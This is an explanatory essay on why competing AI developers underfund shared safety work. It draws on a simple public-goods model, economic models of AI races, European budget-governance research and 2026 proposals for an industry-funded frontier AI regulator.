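# Pooled safety spending among competing AI developers: delegation, negotiated agreements and the problem of enforcement

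## Why rival developers spend too little on shared safety

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and computing power, but some of their safety work is useful to all of them. If one company pays to develop a reliable test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its rivals can use the test without sharing the cost. Economic theory predicts that companies in this position will spend less on such work than they would if they decided together, and that each will be worse off as a result, by its own standards.

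Pooled safety spending is money, computing power or staff that several developers contribute to safety work that benefits them all. This work can include evaluation methods, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It can also include incident reporting schemes, in which developers tell one another about failures and near misses.

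Much other safety work protects only the firm that pays for it. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from giving customers bad legal advice saves it complaints and lawsuits, but does little for anyone else's chatbot. Slowing down differs from both kinds of safety work because a developer that delays a release gives up time and perhaps its lead, which no fund can do on its behalf. A developer can also pay generously into a fund and still race as hard as before. Most formal work on AI competition concerns either a firm's own safety or its speed, so its results apply only partly to pooled spending.

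### A model with five firms

When firms choose freely how much to contribute to a shared pool, they can leave it underfunded, as a simple model illustrates. Its figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of what any developer spends or gains. In the model, five identical firms pay a total of G million dollars a year into a pool. Each firm receives a benefit worth 20√G million dollars a year, regardless of how much it contributed. The square root represents diminishing returns, since a pool four times as large yields only twice the benefit.

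A firm deciding alone gains 10/√G dollars from one more dollar in the pool (the derivative of its benefit, 20√G). It keeps contributing while that gain exceeds one dollar, which is until the pool, G, reaches 100. Each firm then has a benefit of 200 and, if the five split the bill evenly, pays 20 and keeps a net gain of 180. When the firms choose the pool together, they count the gain to all five, 50/√G, so further spending is worthwhile until the pool reaches 2,500. Each firm then contributes 500, receives 1,000 and keeps 500.

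Suppose all five firms have promised 500 each and one withdraws. The pool drops to 2,000, but the firm that left still gets a benefit of about 894 and now pays nothing. The other four each keep about 394 after paying their 500. Benefiting from others' contributions while paying little or nothing is called free riding. All five firms face the same temptation to do it, even if none of them misjudges the danger.

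One generous firm cannot solve the problem by committing first. If it commits 50 instead of 20, the other four need to contribute only 50 between them, rather than 80, to keep the pool at 100. The generous firm then nets 150, while each rival nets 187.5. The gap between the uncoordinated pool and the one the firms would jointly choose also widens as more firms join. The uncoordinated pool stays at 100 however many firms there are, while the jointly chosen pool is 400 for two firms and 10,000 for ten.

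So far the firms share a pool but do not compete. Now suppose each firm loses one dollar of competitive position for every dollar it contributes above its rivals' average, and gains one for every dollar below it, because staff and computing power in the pool are not building products. A dollar that a firm contributes on its own now costs it two, so it stops contributing when 10/√G equals 2, at a pool of 25. The joint optimum stays the same, because any position one firm loses is gained by another, and equal contributions leave every firm's position unchanged.

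| | Pool | Each firm pays | Each firm's benefit | Each firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices, with rivalry | 25 | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| Separate choices, no rivalry | 100 | 20 | 200 | 180 |
| Joint choice, with or without rivalry | 2,500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

*Millions of dollars a year; illustrative figures.*

Matched contributions therefore cost each firm less than unilateral ones. When the pool is at 25, a dollar that one firm adds alone costs it two dollars and returns two. If all five add a dollar together, each pays one and gets back about ten. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate. Two of them are that a company loses little by cooperating when others don't and gains little by failing to cooperate when others do. Rivalry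 increases both the loss and the gain. In the five-firm model, a firm that leaves the joint agreement nets about 1,394 with rivalry, up from 894 without it, because it also gains ground on the four that stayed.

### Public goods and common pools

A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid, and one person's use does not leave less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts goods by these two tests. A stable climate passes both. Ocean fish stocks are open to all, but one fleet's catch leaves less for the next. Satellite networks can serve many users at once, but their owners can shut out those who do not pay, which makes them "club goods". The paper argues that markets may supply too little AI safety because no company can capture all its benefits, while the company that acts bears the costs.

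Some shared safety work can be a club good rather than a pure public good. Developers could share a testing method only with paying members and use the fees to fund the work. Once they publish the method, they can't exclude anyone from using it. Even if they keep it secret, outsiders benefit if it prevents a disaster that would have hit everyone.

People who study government budgets usually worry about the opposite problem, overspending. Suppose five ministries each run a programme that is worth 20√x million dollars to the ministry's own clients when it spends x million. A tax fund charges each ministry's clients a fifth of everyone's spending. Each ministry will spend until another dollar brings its clients only 20 cents of benefit, because 20 cents is all they pay of that dollar. It therefore spends $2,500 million, whereas it would stop at $100 million if it had to cover its own full cost.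 When all five do this, each group of clients pays $2,500 million for a programme worth $1,000 million to it. In the safety pool the two spending levels are reversed, so $2,500 million is the right amount and $100 million is too little.

Rival AI developers spend too little on shared safety because each bears the full cost of its own spending but receives only part of the benefit. This is a common-pool problem in the broad sense, a distortion that arises when those who decide on spending bear only part of its cost or receive only part of its benefit. In government budgets the same problem leads to overspending, since a ministry gets the full benefit of its programme but shares the cost. Budget reformers have used delegation to one authority and negotiated targets largely to hold spending down, whereas shared safety would need these devices to raise it.

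### What models of AI competition assume

Economists have built several models of competition among AI developers, and in most of them rivalry reduces safety. The models described here don't include a common fund that rivals can pay into, so they apply to pooled spending only by analogy, some more closely than others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of arriving first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of reaching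 AGI is negative, whereas in smaller markets a firm can expect to gain from reaching it. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, firms still race because a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always hasten arrival, but their effect on risk reverses at the same critical size.

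In this model, each firm can make only its own system safer, whereas a pool lets firms pay for safety on rivals' systems too. Firms can still free ride on each other's caution, because a catastrophe would affect them all. According to the Harris School, a firm that credibly promises to spend more on safety and move more cautiously should induce its competitors to slow down as well. In the five-firm pool, however, a promise to pay more induces the others to pay less. A developer that hopes to lead by example may therefore have more success by being cautious itself than by paying into a pool.

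Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the division in more detail. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and its own safety, and its share of total performance is its chance of winning. In their base case any developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance that all goes well is the product of the individual chances:

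σ = σ₁ × σ₂ × … × σₙ

Because the developers' levels of safety are multiplied together here, one firm's dollar cannot replace another's as it can in a pool. Care by one developer is worth less when its rivals are careless, since their failure would ruin everyone anyway. This supports a pool that pays for safety at the weakest developer, though Jensen and colleagues do not study one. They study the price of computing power instead, and find that a modest subsidy to one developer may reduce overall safety by encouraging it to compete harder. A subsidy large enough to put its rivals out of contention can bring the chance of disaster close to zero.

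In another group of models, firms choose only their speed, and safety effort is outside their control. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much computing power to put into capability research. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, and going faster also helps it compete for commercial leadership. In the paper's scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. These figures rest on another group's worked example and on assumed parameters, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

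Gan also divides the damage between the contest and the shared hazard, but each one's share depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability if full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. The order also matters in the five-firm pool. If the rivalry ends first, the pool rises only from 25 to 100. If the firms first learn to count one another's benefits, it rises to 625, and ending the rivalry then adds the remaining 1,875. Neither model therefore proves that one of the two forces is the real cause.

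One of Gan's side calculations suggests that more money alone would leave the risk of catastrophe high. If a rule made every lab raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from the baseline of 5 per cent to 25 per cent, the probability of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that returns to safety research diminish quickly, so that five times the share produces learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation also leaves out a shared pool, which might achieve more with the same money by reducing duplicated work. Even so, the gap between the two results is large.

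*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, which can stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate outside their control. Danger begins once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold. If the resulting hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone. At intermediate hazard, racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazard only pacing is. Nobody in the model pays for safety, but a pool could be added as spending that makes the threshold rise faster, which would widen the range of conditions in which pacing can hold. But when danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

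In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, firms can stop for good. The outcome depends on whether each firm trusts the other to be rational and can see that the other has stopped. The models differ on whether fear of the catastrophe helps. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe affects every player's payoff equally, so making it worse does not change when they deploy or slow the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leading firm reduces the danger it faces by pausing, so a high enough hazard rules out racing. Much depends on whether a developer believes its own restraint changes the odds of catastrophe, and each model assumes an answer.

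The closest model of shared safety is in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which covers everyday accidents in a supply chain and leaves out catastrophic risk. One provider supplies a large language model to several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. The provider's safety training benefits all the firms, while each firm's own training benefits only itself. The provider may invest too little because it recovers the value of its training only through fees negotiated separately with each firm. Under subscription fees, a provider with half the bargaining power counts only half of the value its training creates. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but separate bargaining gives them no way to do so. They lack something close to a safety pool, but its members would be one supplier's customers rather than rival developers.

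### Rewards that already exist

Even without an agreement, developers spend on safety for ordinary commercial reasons. Askell and colleagues give the standard ones: customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for it, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators impose further costs. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that law and markets have already made failure expensive for these companies.

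Tsoy finds that competition can even lead the firms that build on the provider's model to spend too much on safety from the industry's point of view. Each firm counts the sales that a safer product wins from its rivals but ignores the rivals' loss.

In the five-firm model, this reverses the effect of rivalry. If each dollar a firm contributes above its rivals' average wins back 50 cents of business from them, the net cost of that dollar is 50 cents, and the uncoordinated pool rises to 400. If it wins back 80 cents, the pool reaches 2,500 without any agreement. Above 80 cents, the firms overspend, as Tsoy's firms do. The case for pooling therefore depends on the market rewarding contributions weakly or not at all.

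Customers seem to give developers little reason to fund shared safety work. They can reward a developer whose product is safer than its rivals', but a testing method that every developer uses gives none of them that advantage. A developer might still earn goodwill for contributing, but customers are badly placed to judge what its contribution is worth. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can assess even the safety of a complex AI system they use themselves. Many of the harms would also fall on people who bought nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that private incentives weaken when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

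Some of the competitive pressure may be milder than this. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants often do better than pioneers, partly because they can use what the pioneers learned. If being first in AI brings little advantage, the rivalry cost shrinks. Free riding would remain, and in the five-firm model it keeps the pool at 100 even without rivalry.

Liability has a similar gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets and courts together deter accidents that hurt a firm's own customers far better than catastrophes that hurt third parties. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and favours an insurance mandate, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill. But his account of safety research does not depend on that remedy. He argues that safety research resembles basic research, with high upfront costs and benefits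 that spill over to competitors, and that firms tend to underfund such work. He finds little sign that the major developers are too poor to pay damages, which would be the simplest explanation for weak liability.

AI developers partly share a reputation, which weakens the reward for being careful. Trout compares a serious AI accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and expects the damage to spread across the whole industry. A developer that prevents such an accident also protects its competitors' reputations, but cannot charge them for it.

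## Delegation and contracts in public budgets

In the 1990s the economist Jürgen von Hagen and several co-authors found that European governments with low deficits had usually dealt with the common-pool problem in one of two ways. Some gave a finance minister power over the other ministers, which this literature calls delegation. In others, the governing parties negotiated spending targets and held one another to them. These agreements are called contracts, though most are political bargains rather than legal documents.

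Von Hagen and Harden (1995), in *Budget Processes and Commitment to Fiscal Discipline*, model a cabinet whose spending ministers pass much of the cost of their programmes on to other taxpayers and gain personally from bigger budgets, through prestige and grateful constituents. When the ministers negotiate targets together, they have to consider the taxes everyone pays, which eliminates the overspending caused by shared taxation. But they still bargain for larger budgets because they gain personally from them. A finance minister with no programme to run has less of this personal motive and, given enough power, can overrule the spending ministers.

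Suppose each minister in the previous section's five-ministry example values an extra dollar of budget at 10 cents for its own sake. Acting separately, each spends $10,000 million, because the personal gain offsets half of the 20 cents that a dollar costs the ministry's clients in tax. If the five negotiate, each programme shrinks to about $123 million. A finance minister who could impose the collective view would hold it to $100 million, so negotiated targets do almost as well as delegation here. If the personal gain were 50 cents on the dollar, however, negotiation would leave each programme at $400 million, four times the right size. Von Hagen and Harden favour targets where shared taxation is the main problem, and delegation where ministers strongly value spending for its own sake.

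### A budget round under each design

Under delegation, the finance minister acts first. *Electoral Institutions, Cabinet Negotiations, and Budget Deficits in the European Union* (Hallerberg and von Hagen 1999) describes how the French prime minister and finance minister sent every ministry a "framework letter" with its spending target. The finance minister then negotiated adjustments with one ministry at a time, and the prime minister settled any disputes. In Britain, a minister who disagreed with the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, had to go to a committee of senior colleagues who ran no departments. They had no budgets of their own, so the minister could not win them over by offering to support their bids.

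The proposal then goes to parliament, where rules limit the changes members can make. Some rules require members who propose extra spending to find an equal saving or new revenue. Once the financial year begins, the finance minister monitors what ministries spend and can block payments or impose cash limits. These controls matter because a minister gains by overspending while the others keep to the budget, just as a firm in the five-firm model gains by leaving a pool that the others still fund.

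Under contracts, the budget round starts with an agreement among the parties, often negotiated while they are still forming the government. In the Netherlands, the parties wrote explicit budget targets into the coalition agreement. The finance minister checks each ministry's plans against the targets but has little say over what the targets are. Parliament watches ministers more closely than under delegation, since each party wants to know whether its partners are keeping to the agreement. Each Dutch parliamentary committee followed a particular ministry, and its chair had to come from a different party than the minister. During the financial year, the finance minister needs largely the same powers as under delegation to detect and stop overspending.

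Delegation and contracts differ in the last resort against a minister who overspends, as von Hagen (2005) explains in his survey *Political Economy of Fiscal Institutions*. Under delegation, the prime minister can dismiss the minister, which harms the minister much more than the government. Under contracts, coalition partners usually cannot dismiss each other's ministers, so their last resort is to leave the coalition and bring down the government, which punishes everyone in it.

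The two kinds of negotiation also reveal different information. Von Hagen and Harden suggest that a finance minister who questions ministries one by one is good at finding waste but learns less about which policies deserve the money. A full cabinet argues about political priorities and tends to leave administrative costs alone. They conclude that delegation suits governments unsure what programmes ought to cost, while targets suit those unsure what to aim for.

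### Why the choice depends on who governs

A finance minister's party membership causes little trouble in a one-party government, because the other ministers want roughly the same things from the budget. In a coalition, the other parties have reason to fear that the minister will protect programmes for the minister's own voters and cut programmes for theirs. Hallerberg and von Hagen argue that coalition parties therefore refuse to grant the minister strong powers, and that a minister with weak powers cannot control spending.

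Competition between coalition parties helps enforce contracts. A party loses support when its partner overspends, because the money goes to the partner's voters. It can threaten to walk out, since it may have other parties to govern with and its partner may fear an election more than it does. In the Netherlands, no party could expect to win a majority alone, so a reputation for breaking agreements could keep a party out of later governments. A party governing alone faces no comparable threat. If its ministers ignore their targets, the cabinet is unlikely to call an election to punish them and can abandon the targets instead.

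Germany did not fit a simple division between one-party governments and coalitions, because it always had coalitions yet relied on a strong finance minister. Hallerberg and von Hagen's explanation is that German coalition partners usually promised voters before an election that they would govern together again, so they won or lost as a bloc. The exception, the coalition of 1966 to 1969, supports their argument. The two largest parties governed together while expecting to fight each other at the next election, and they used negotiated spending targets. After that coalition ended, the law still required medium-term plans, but they no longer had any practical importance.

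The later work therefore replaced the number of parties with the ideological distance between them. Hallerberg, Strauch and von Hagen (2009) call the alternative to delegation and contracts "fiefdom" governance, in which ministries decide their spending separately. They argue that both designs outperform it if the design matches the political system.

Country size could explain part of the same pattern. Von Hagen and Harden noted that, among the countries that restrained spending in the 1970s and 1980s, the large ones (France, Britain and Germany) all used delegation, while the small ones (Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) all used numerical targets. They suggested that targets are harder to police in a large and complicated administration. With six countries, it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of party politics.

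### The European evidence

In an early comparison, von Hagen and Harden ranked the 12 countries that then belonged to the European Community by how far their budget rules favoured the collective interest. From 1986 to 1990, deficits averaged 1.2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the three highest-ranked countries and 11.2 per cent in the three lowest-ranked. Both delegation and contracts could raise a country's rank, so the ranking could not show which worked better.

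Hallerberg and von Hagen separately examined delegation to a strong finance minister and negotiated budget targets in 15 countries from 1981 to 1994. Between 1990 and 1994, deficits averaged 2.7 per cent of GDP in countries using either design and 7.6 per cent in countries using neither. After accounting for economic conditions and the type of government, they found that annual growth in public debt was 1.95 percentage points of GDP lower under a strong finance minister and 1.45 points lower under targets. In a separate calculation, debt grew nearly three points faster in years when the government changed, but either design offset most of that increase.

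Contracts were also harder to establish. Of the twelve countries that Hallerberg and von Hagen expected to use targets, only six did. Germany delegated instead, and Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden used neither design. These averages therefore describe countries that reached an agreement and don't reflect how hard it was to reach one.

*The design of fiscal rules and forms of governance in European Union countries* (Hallerberg, Strauch and von Hagen, 2006) is the fullest test of the match between budget design and type of government. They surveyed officials in finance ministries, parliaments and central banks in 1991, 2001 and 2004, and scored 15 countries on 19 features of the budget process. They combined these scores into two indices, each from 0 to 1, for delegation and for the strictness of multi-year targets. They related the indices to the yearly change in public debt from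 1985 to 2004, separately for governments whose parties were politically close and those whose parties were far apart.

| Effect of raising each index from 0 to 1 | Delegation | Multi-year targets |
|---|---|---|
| Closely aligned governments | −2.85 (1.46) | −1.68 (0.93) |
| Ideologically dispersed governments | +1.60 (2.86) | −1.28 (0.64) |

*Change in yearly debt growth, in percentage points of GDP, as estimated by Hallerberg and colleagues; standard errors in brackets.*

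An increase from 0 to 1 would mean going from no such rules to the strictest possible ones. A reform might achieve something closer to a quarter of that. An increase of that size would slow debt growth by about 0.7 points a year through delegation in a closely aligned government, and by about 0.3 points through targets in a dispersed one, which would still be substantial if it continued for a decade.

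Hallerberg and colleagues' estimates only partly support their conclusion that each design works where their theory predicts. Delegation has no measurable benefit in dispersed governments, but the estimate is so imprecise that a sizeable benefit remains possible. Targets appear to reduce debt at least as much in closely aligned governments as in dispersed ones, though the estimate for aligned governments is less certain. In later estimates that compare each of 14 countries with itself over time, from 1984 to 2003, both designs are associated with smaller deficits when the governing parties are far apart. This casts more doubt on the predicted match between design and government. The evidence that some central discipline helps is therefore stronger than the evidence about which kind suits which government.

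Hallerberg and colleagues also found that debt grew by about two percentage points of GDP more in election years under closely aligned governments, but found no clear election effect under dispersed ones. This fits the idea that competing parties restrain each other, since coalition partners have good reason to block spending that would help a rival win votes.

Countries choose their own budget institutions, which weakens all these figures as evidence of the institutions' effects. Von Hagen's survey notes that governments often centralise budgeting after a fiscal crisis, as France did in the 1950s and Sweden in the 1990s. A crisis can also persuade voters to accept cuts, and the new rules may then get credit for the effects of that change in opinion. The bias can also make rules look less effective than they are. In Central and Eastern Europe, countries with deeper social divisions adopted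 more centralised procedures, so the strictest rules may have gone to the countries with the hardest problems.

Hallerberg and colleagues tested for bias by using each country's debt and budget rules in 1991 to predict its later reforms, and found no sign of it. But most countries had only one major reform in the period, which left little change within each country to study. Lasting differences between countries, such as how much debt their voters tolerate, could still explain some of the result.

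### A contract between states

Every government in these studies had courts, tax offices and an electorate. In 1997, members of the European Union (EU) adopted the Stability and Growth Pact, which applied the contract design to states that had no government above them. They were about to share a currency and feared that heavy borrowing by one would harm the rest. Under the Pact and the treaty it was based on, they agreed to keep yearly deficits within 3 per cent of GDP and public debt within 60 per cent, or falling towards it. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, monitored them. A council of their own finance ministers decided whether to act against a country that broke the limits, and could eventually fine it if it belonged to the currency union.

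In November 2003 the ministers had to decide whether to act against France and Germany, the two largest economies in the euro area, which had both exceeded the deficit limit. The Commission had recommended the step that comes before sanctions, but the ministers declined to take it and suspended the proceedings. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not oblige the ministers to vote for the Commission's proposal, and in 2005 governments rewrote the Pact to allow more exceptions. Any minister who voted to punish France or Germany had to consider that their own country might one day face the same vote.

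Greece's official deficit figures were wrong. Revised statistics in 2004 showed that the deficit had been above 3 per cent of GDP in every year since 1997, including 1999, the year used to judge whether Greece could join the euro. In October 2009 a new government replaced the forecast for that year's deficit, 3.7 per cent of GDP, with one of 12.5 per cent. The final figure was above 15 per cent. The earlier forecast had made Greece seem close to the 3 per cent limit, and its partners had no reliable way of checking.

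Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, relied heavily on data from governments. After the 2004 revisions, member states gave it only limited powers to investigate. In 2010, with Greece in crisis, they allowed its staff to examine the public accounts behind the figures. A 2011 law added fines for misreporting, and in 2015 the ministers fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misstated its spending. The ministers have been less willing to punish deficits. In 2016 they found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce theirs, but set both fines at zero.

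Countries appear to have met the EU's numerical budget rules in only about half of cases over the Pact's first two decades, according to counts by the European Fiscal Board, which advises the Commission. Von Hagen's survey cites research showing that the deficit limit did not effectively constrain the large member states, and that governments used creative accounting to get around it.

Annett (2006), in the IMF working paper *Enforcement and the Stability and Growth Pact*, judges the Pact a success in numerous countries. These tended to be smaller, with more volatile economies, and already budgeted by targets and contracts at home. Where the Pact worked less well, Annett suggests domestic reforms that make breaking the rules more damaging to a government's reputation. International commitments seem to hold best where domestic politicians also have a reason to enforce them.

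Before the euro began, the members could also threaten to exclude a country with excessive deficits from the currency, but this threat ended once the country had joined. The data offer little evidence that the threat had restrained governments. Hallerberg and colleagues found that countries further above the 3 per cent limit between 1992 and 1997 did not restrain their debt significantly more, after allowing for their own budget institutions and economic conditions.

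### What carries over to shared safety

Delegation and contracts could each, in principle, raise spending as well as restrain it. In the five-firm model, a central authority could choose the pool of 2,500, or the firms could agree on it by bargaining together. Either way, someone would need to check that each firm paid what it owed.

A bargain among developers would still leave out the interests of everyone else, much as ministers who negotiate still prefer large budgets. If the public gains as much from the pool as the five firms do together, the right pool is 10,000, but the firms still have no reason of their own to go beyond 2,500. An authority that answered to the public could aim for a larger pool.

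Rival developers resemble a dispersed coalition more than a one-party cabinet. They compete for customers and staff, and each would worry that a central authority might direct the pooled money to research that suited a rival. According to the reasoning in the budget literature, this makes delegation hard to agree on and a contract more suitable. But developers lack the main things that make either design work inside a government.

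A finance minister controls money that the state has already collected, so if talks with a ministry break down, the minister can refuse the bid and the money stays in the treasury. With a safety pool, the money stays with the developer when talks break down. If a firm refuses to pay its 500, the authority has nothing to withhold and must find a way to make the firm pay. The finance minister can rely on the state's power to tax, but an authority created by the developers would not have that power.

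Coalition partners hold office together and can all lose it, and the party that brings the government down may find a place in the next one. Developers have no shared office to lose and no prospect of a better partner. In the five-firm model, if one firm leaves the pool, the other four do best by contributing 400 each, for a net gain of 400 each. If they dissolve the pool in protest and every firm goes back to choosing separately, each nets only 180. The firm that left therefore has good reason to doubt that the others would dissolve the pool. It also stays in business either way and can keep using whatever safety work the others publish.

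## The case for a single authority that sets and spends the contributions

A developer that can leave a shared pool and keep its money has little reason to stay. Supporters of a single authority would remove that choice by law. A common authority would have power over every competitor, including those that never consented. It would set a levy that every developer must pay and spend the money on safety work that helps all of them.

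One argument for a single authority is speed. Five firms that bargain over their contributions have ten pairs of rivals to satisfy, and ten firms have 45. They must reopen the bargain whenever the work changes, and AI safety tests go out of date quickly. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. A single authority can make such revisions without new negotiations.

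An authority would also consider the gains to every member, which no firm does when deciding alone, so it could fund work that has no value unless it is fully funded. Suppose a testing centre costs $300 million a year and is worth $100 million a year to each of five firms. No firm would build it alone, but if an authority charges each firm $60 million a year, each gains $40 million. Hassabis argues that a standards body would need substantial funding to attract world-class staff and buy the computing power for large-scale tests. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adds that the staff of such a body could hold security clearances and so work with classified information about threats.

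### Who can safely make the decision

In the five-firm model, the firms could hand the decision to any one of themselves, provided that all five must pay the same. Suppose the law lets one firm choose a levy of t million dollars a year. The pool is then 5t, and the firm that chooses has a net gain of

20√(5t) − t

Raising the levy t by a dollar costs this firm one dollar but adds five to the pool, so the firm keeps raising it until its extra benefit, 50/√(5t), falls to one dollar. That happens at a levy of 500 and a pool of 2,500, which is what the five firms would choose jointly. The firm would choose this levy even if it didn't care about its rivals. Rivalry doesn't change its choice, because all five pay the same.

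The equal levy protects the other four firms. A firm that could exempt itself could charge each of the others about 1,213 before they would do better with no authority. At that level, it would gain about 1,393 a year, while each of the others would keep 180.

An equal levy also doesn't stop a firm from misusing its control over spending. If the firm in charge chose research only half as useful to its rivals, each rival would pay 500 for a benefit of 500 and gain nothing overall.

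Real developers also differ in how much they would gain from a pool. A firm that valued it twice as highly as the others would set the levy at 2,000, and the others would only get their money back. A firm that valued it half as highly would set it at 125, and the others would keep 375 each, which is less than 500 but about twice what they keep without an authority.

Elections would guard against a delegate with unusual preferences, since four firms with typical preferences would outvote a fifth with unusual ones. They offer less protection against a majority that spends the pool on its own needs. The case for delegation is therefore strongest when the law fixes how the members share the cost and someone other than a competitor directs the spending.

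### The powers it would need

Mark Thomas (2026) offers the most detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to it and fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and can overrule it. Thomas wants Congress to create a similar body for the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

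Such a body needs a legal definition of who must belong, because a developer that the definition misses can free ride just like one that leaves the pool. Thomas would start with every organisation that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today. Google accepts it as a starting point but soon wants to replace it with a test of what models can do. Thomas would let the supervising agency move the threshold, because established developers would otherwise set it to suit themselves. The agency could also name individual companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid membership.

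Small developers have reason to worry about where that line falls. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for compulsory risk assessments and audits. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks argued big developers can absorb these fixed costs but the makers of the many small custom models that businesses use cannot.

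An authority can answer part of this objection by charging each firm in proportion to its benefit. Suppose one of the five firms is small and gets a quarter of the usual benefit. The joint optimum then falls to a pool of about 1,806. If the firms split this equally, each pays 361, which is more than the 213 the small firm gets back. With proportional shares, the small firm pays 106 and the others pay 425 each, and everyone gains. Every firm would then choose this pool if it alone decided the size.

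A fair levy would not reduce the cost of passing the tests, and that cost is closer to what Sacks had in mind. The authority could pay for the tests out of the pool, or excuse smaller developers from them. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities. But small models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

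No authority can observe how much each developer benefits, and a developer charged according to its benefit has an incentive to understate it. Thomas would instead base the levy on spending on computing power. The levy would be a percentage of that spending, within a minimum and maximum fixed by law. The companies that supply the computing power would pay it and pass the cost on to their customers.

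Collecting the levy from suppliers works like withholding tax from wages, because the money is taken before the developer can refuse to pay. This would give the authority some of the control that a finance minister has over money already in the treasury. Some developers, including Google, run their own data centres, so the levy would have to cover computing power used in-house. The levy would also make a developer's own safety experiments more expensive, unless the law exempted them.

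The authority must then spend the money well. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost about $200 million a year, excluding computing power. He doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much, which is one reason he prefers a private body to a government agency.

If the authority misjudges how much to collect, the mistake affects every firm at once. In the five-firm model, though, any pool between 100 and 8,100 leaves the firms better off than separate choices do, so the authority could collect three times the ideal amount and still do some good.

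A mistake about what to buy could be worse. If every developer relies on one test and that test cannot detect a dangerous ability, the danger goes unnoticed in all their models. If two independent tests each missed one danger in ten, together they would miss only one in a hundred, though real tests often miss the same dangers.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top score on existing tests, and a certified system may change the next month. They would have several independent organisations evaluate models with common tools, and would tell the public that early results are provisional. A central authority could fund more than one laboratory and more than one method.

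Finally, the authority must be able to inspect its members and punish them. Thomas's inspectors would work separately from the staff who design the tests. They would examine everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including for models that developers use only internally. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervising agency would handle suspensions and large fines. Developers could appeal to the board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.

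A penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from cheating. In the five-firm model, a firm that withholds its 500 gains about 394, or 894 with rivalry, so the penalty must exceed that amount. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the penalty must be more than twice the gain. Critics say FINRA's penalties are too small to meet this standard. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports the view of Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules.

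### The proposals of 2026

Thomas first suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and the idea gained support after the US government intervened against two developers. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable its newest models temporarily, and OpenAI changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that the government had overreacted, and they had negotiated with no established procedure.

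In its June framework, Google proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency, but gives no formula for dividing the cost. Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model, and the board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Each year an outside auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor's report to the organization would be confidential, which would protect trade secrets but keep rivals from learning from one another's failures.

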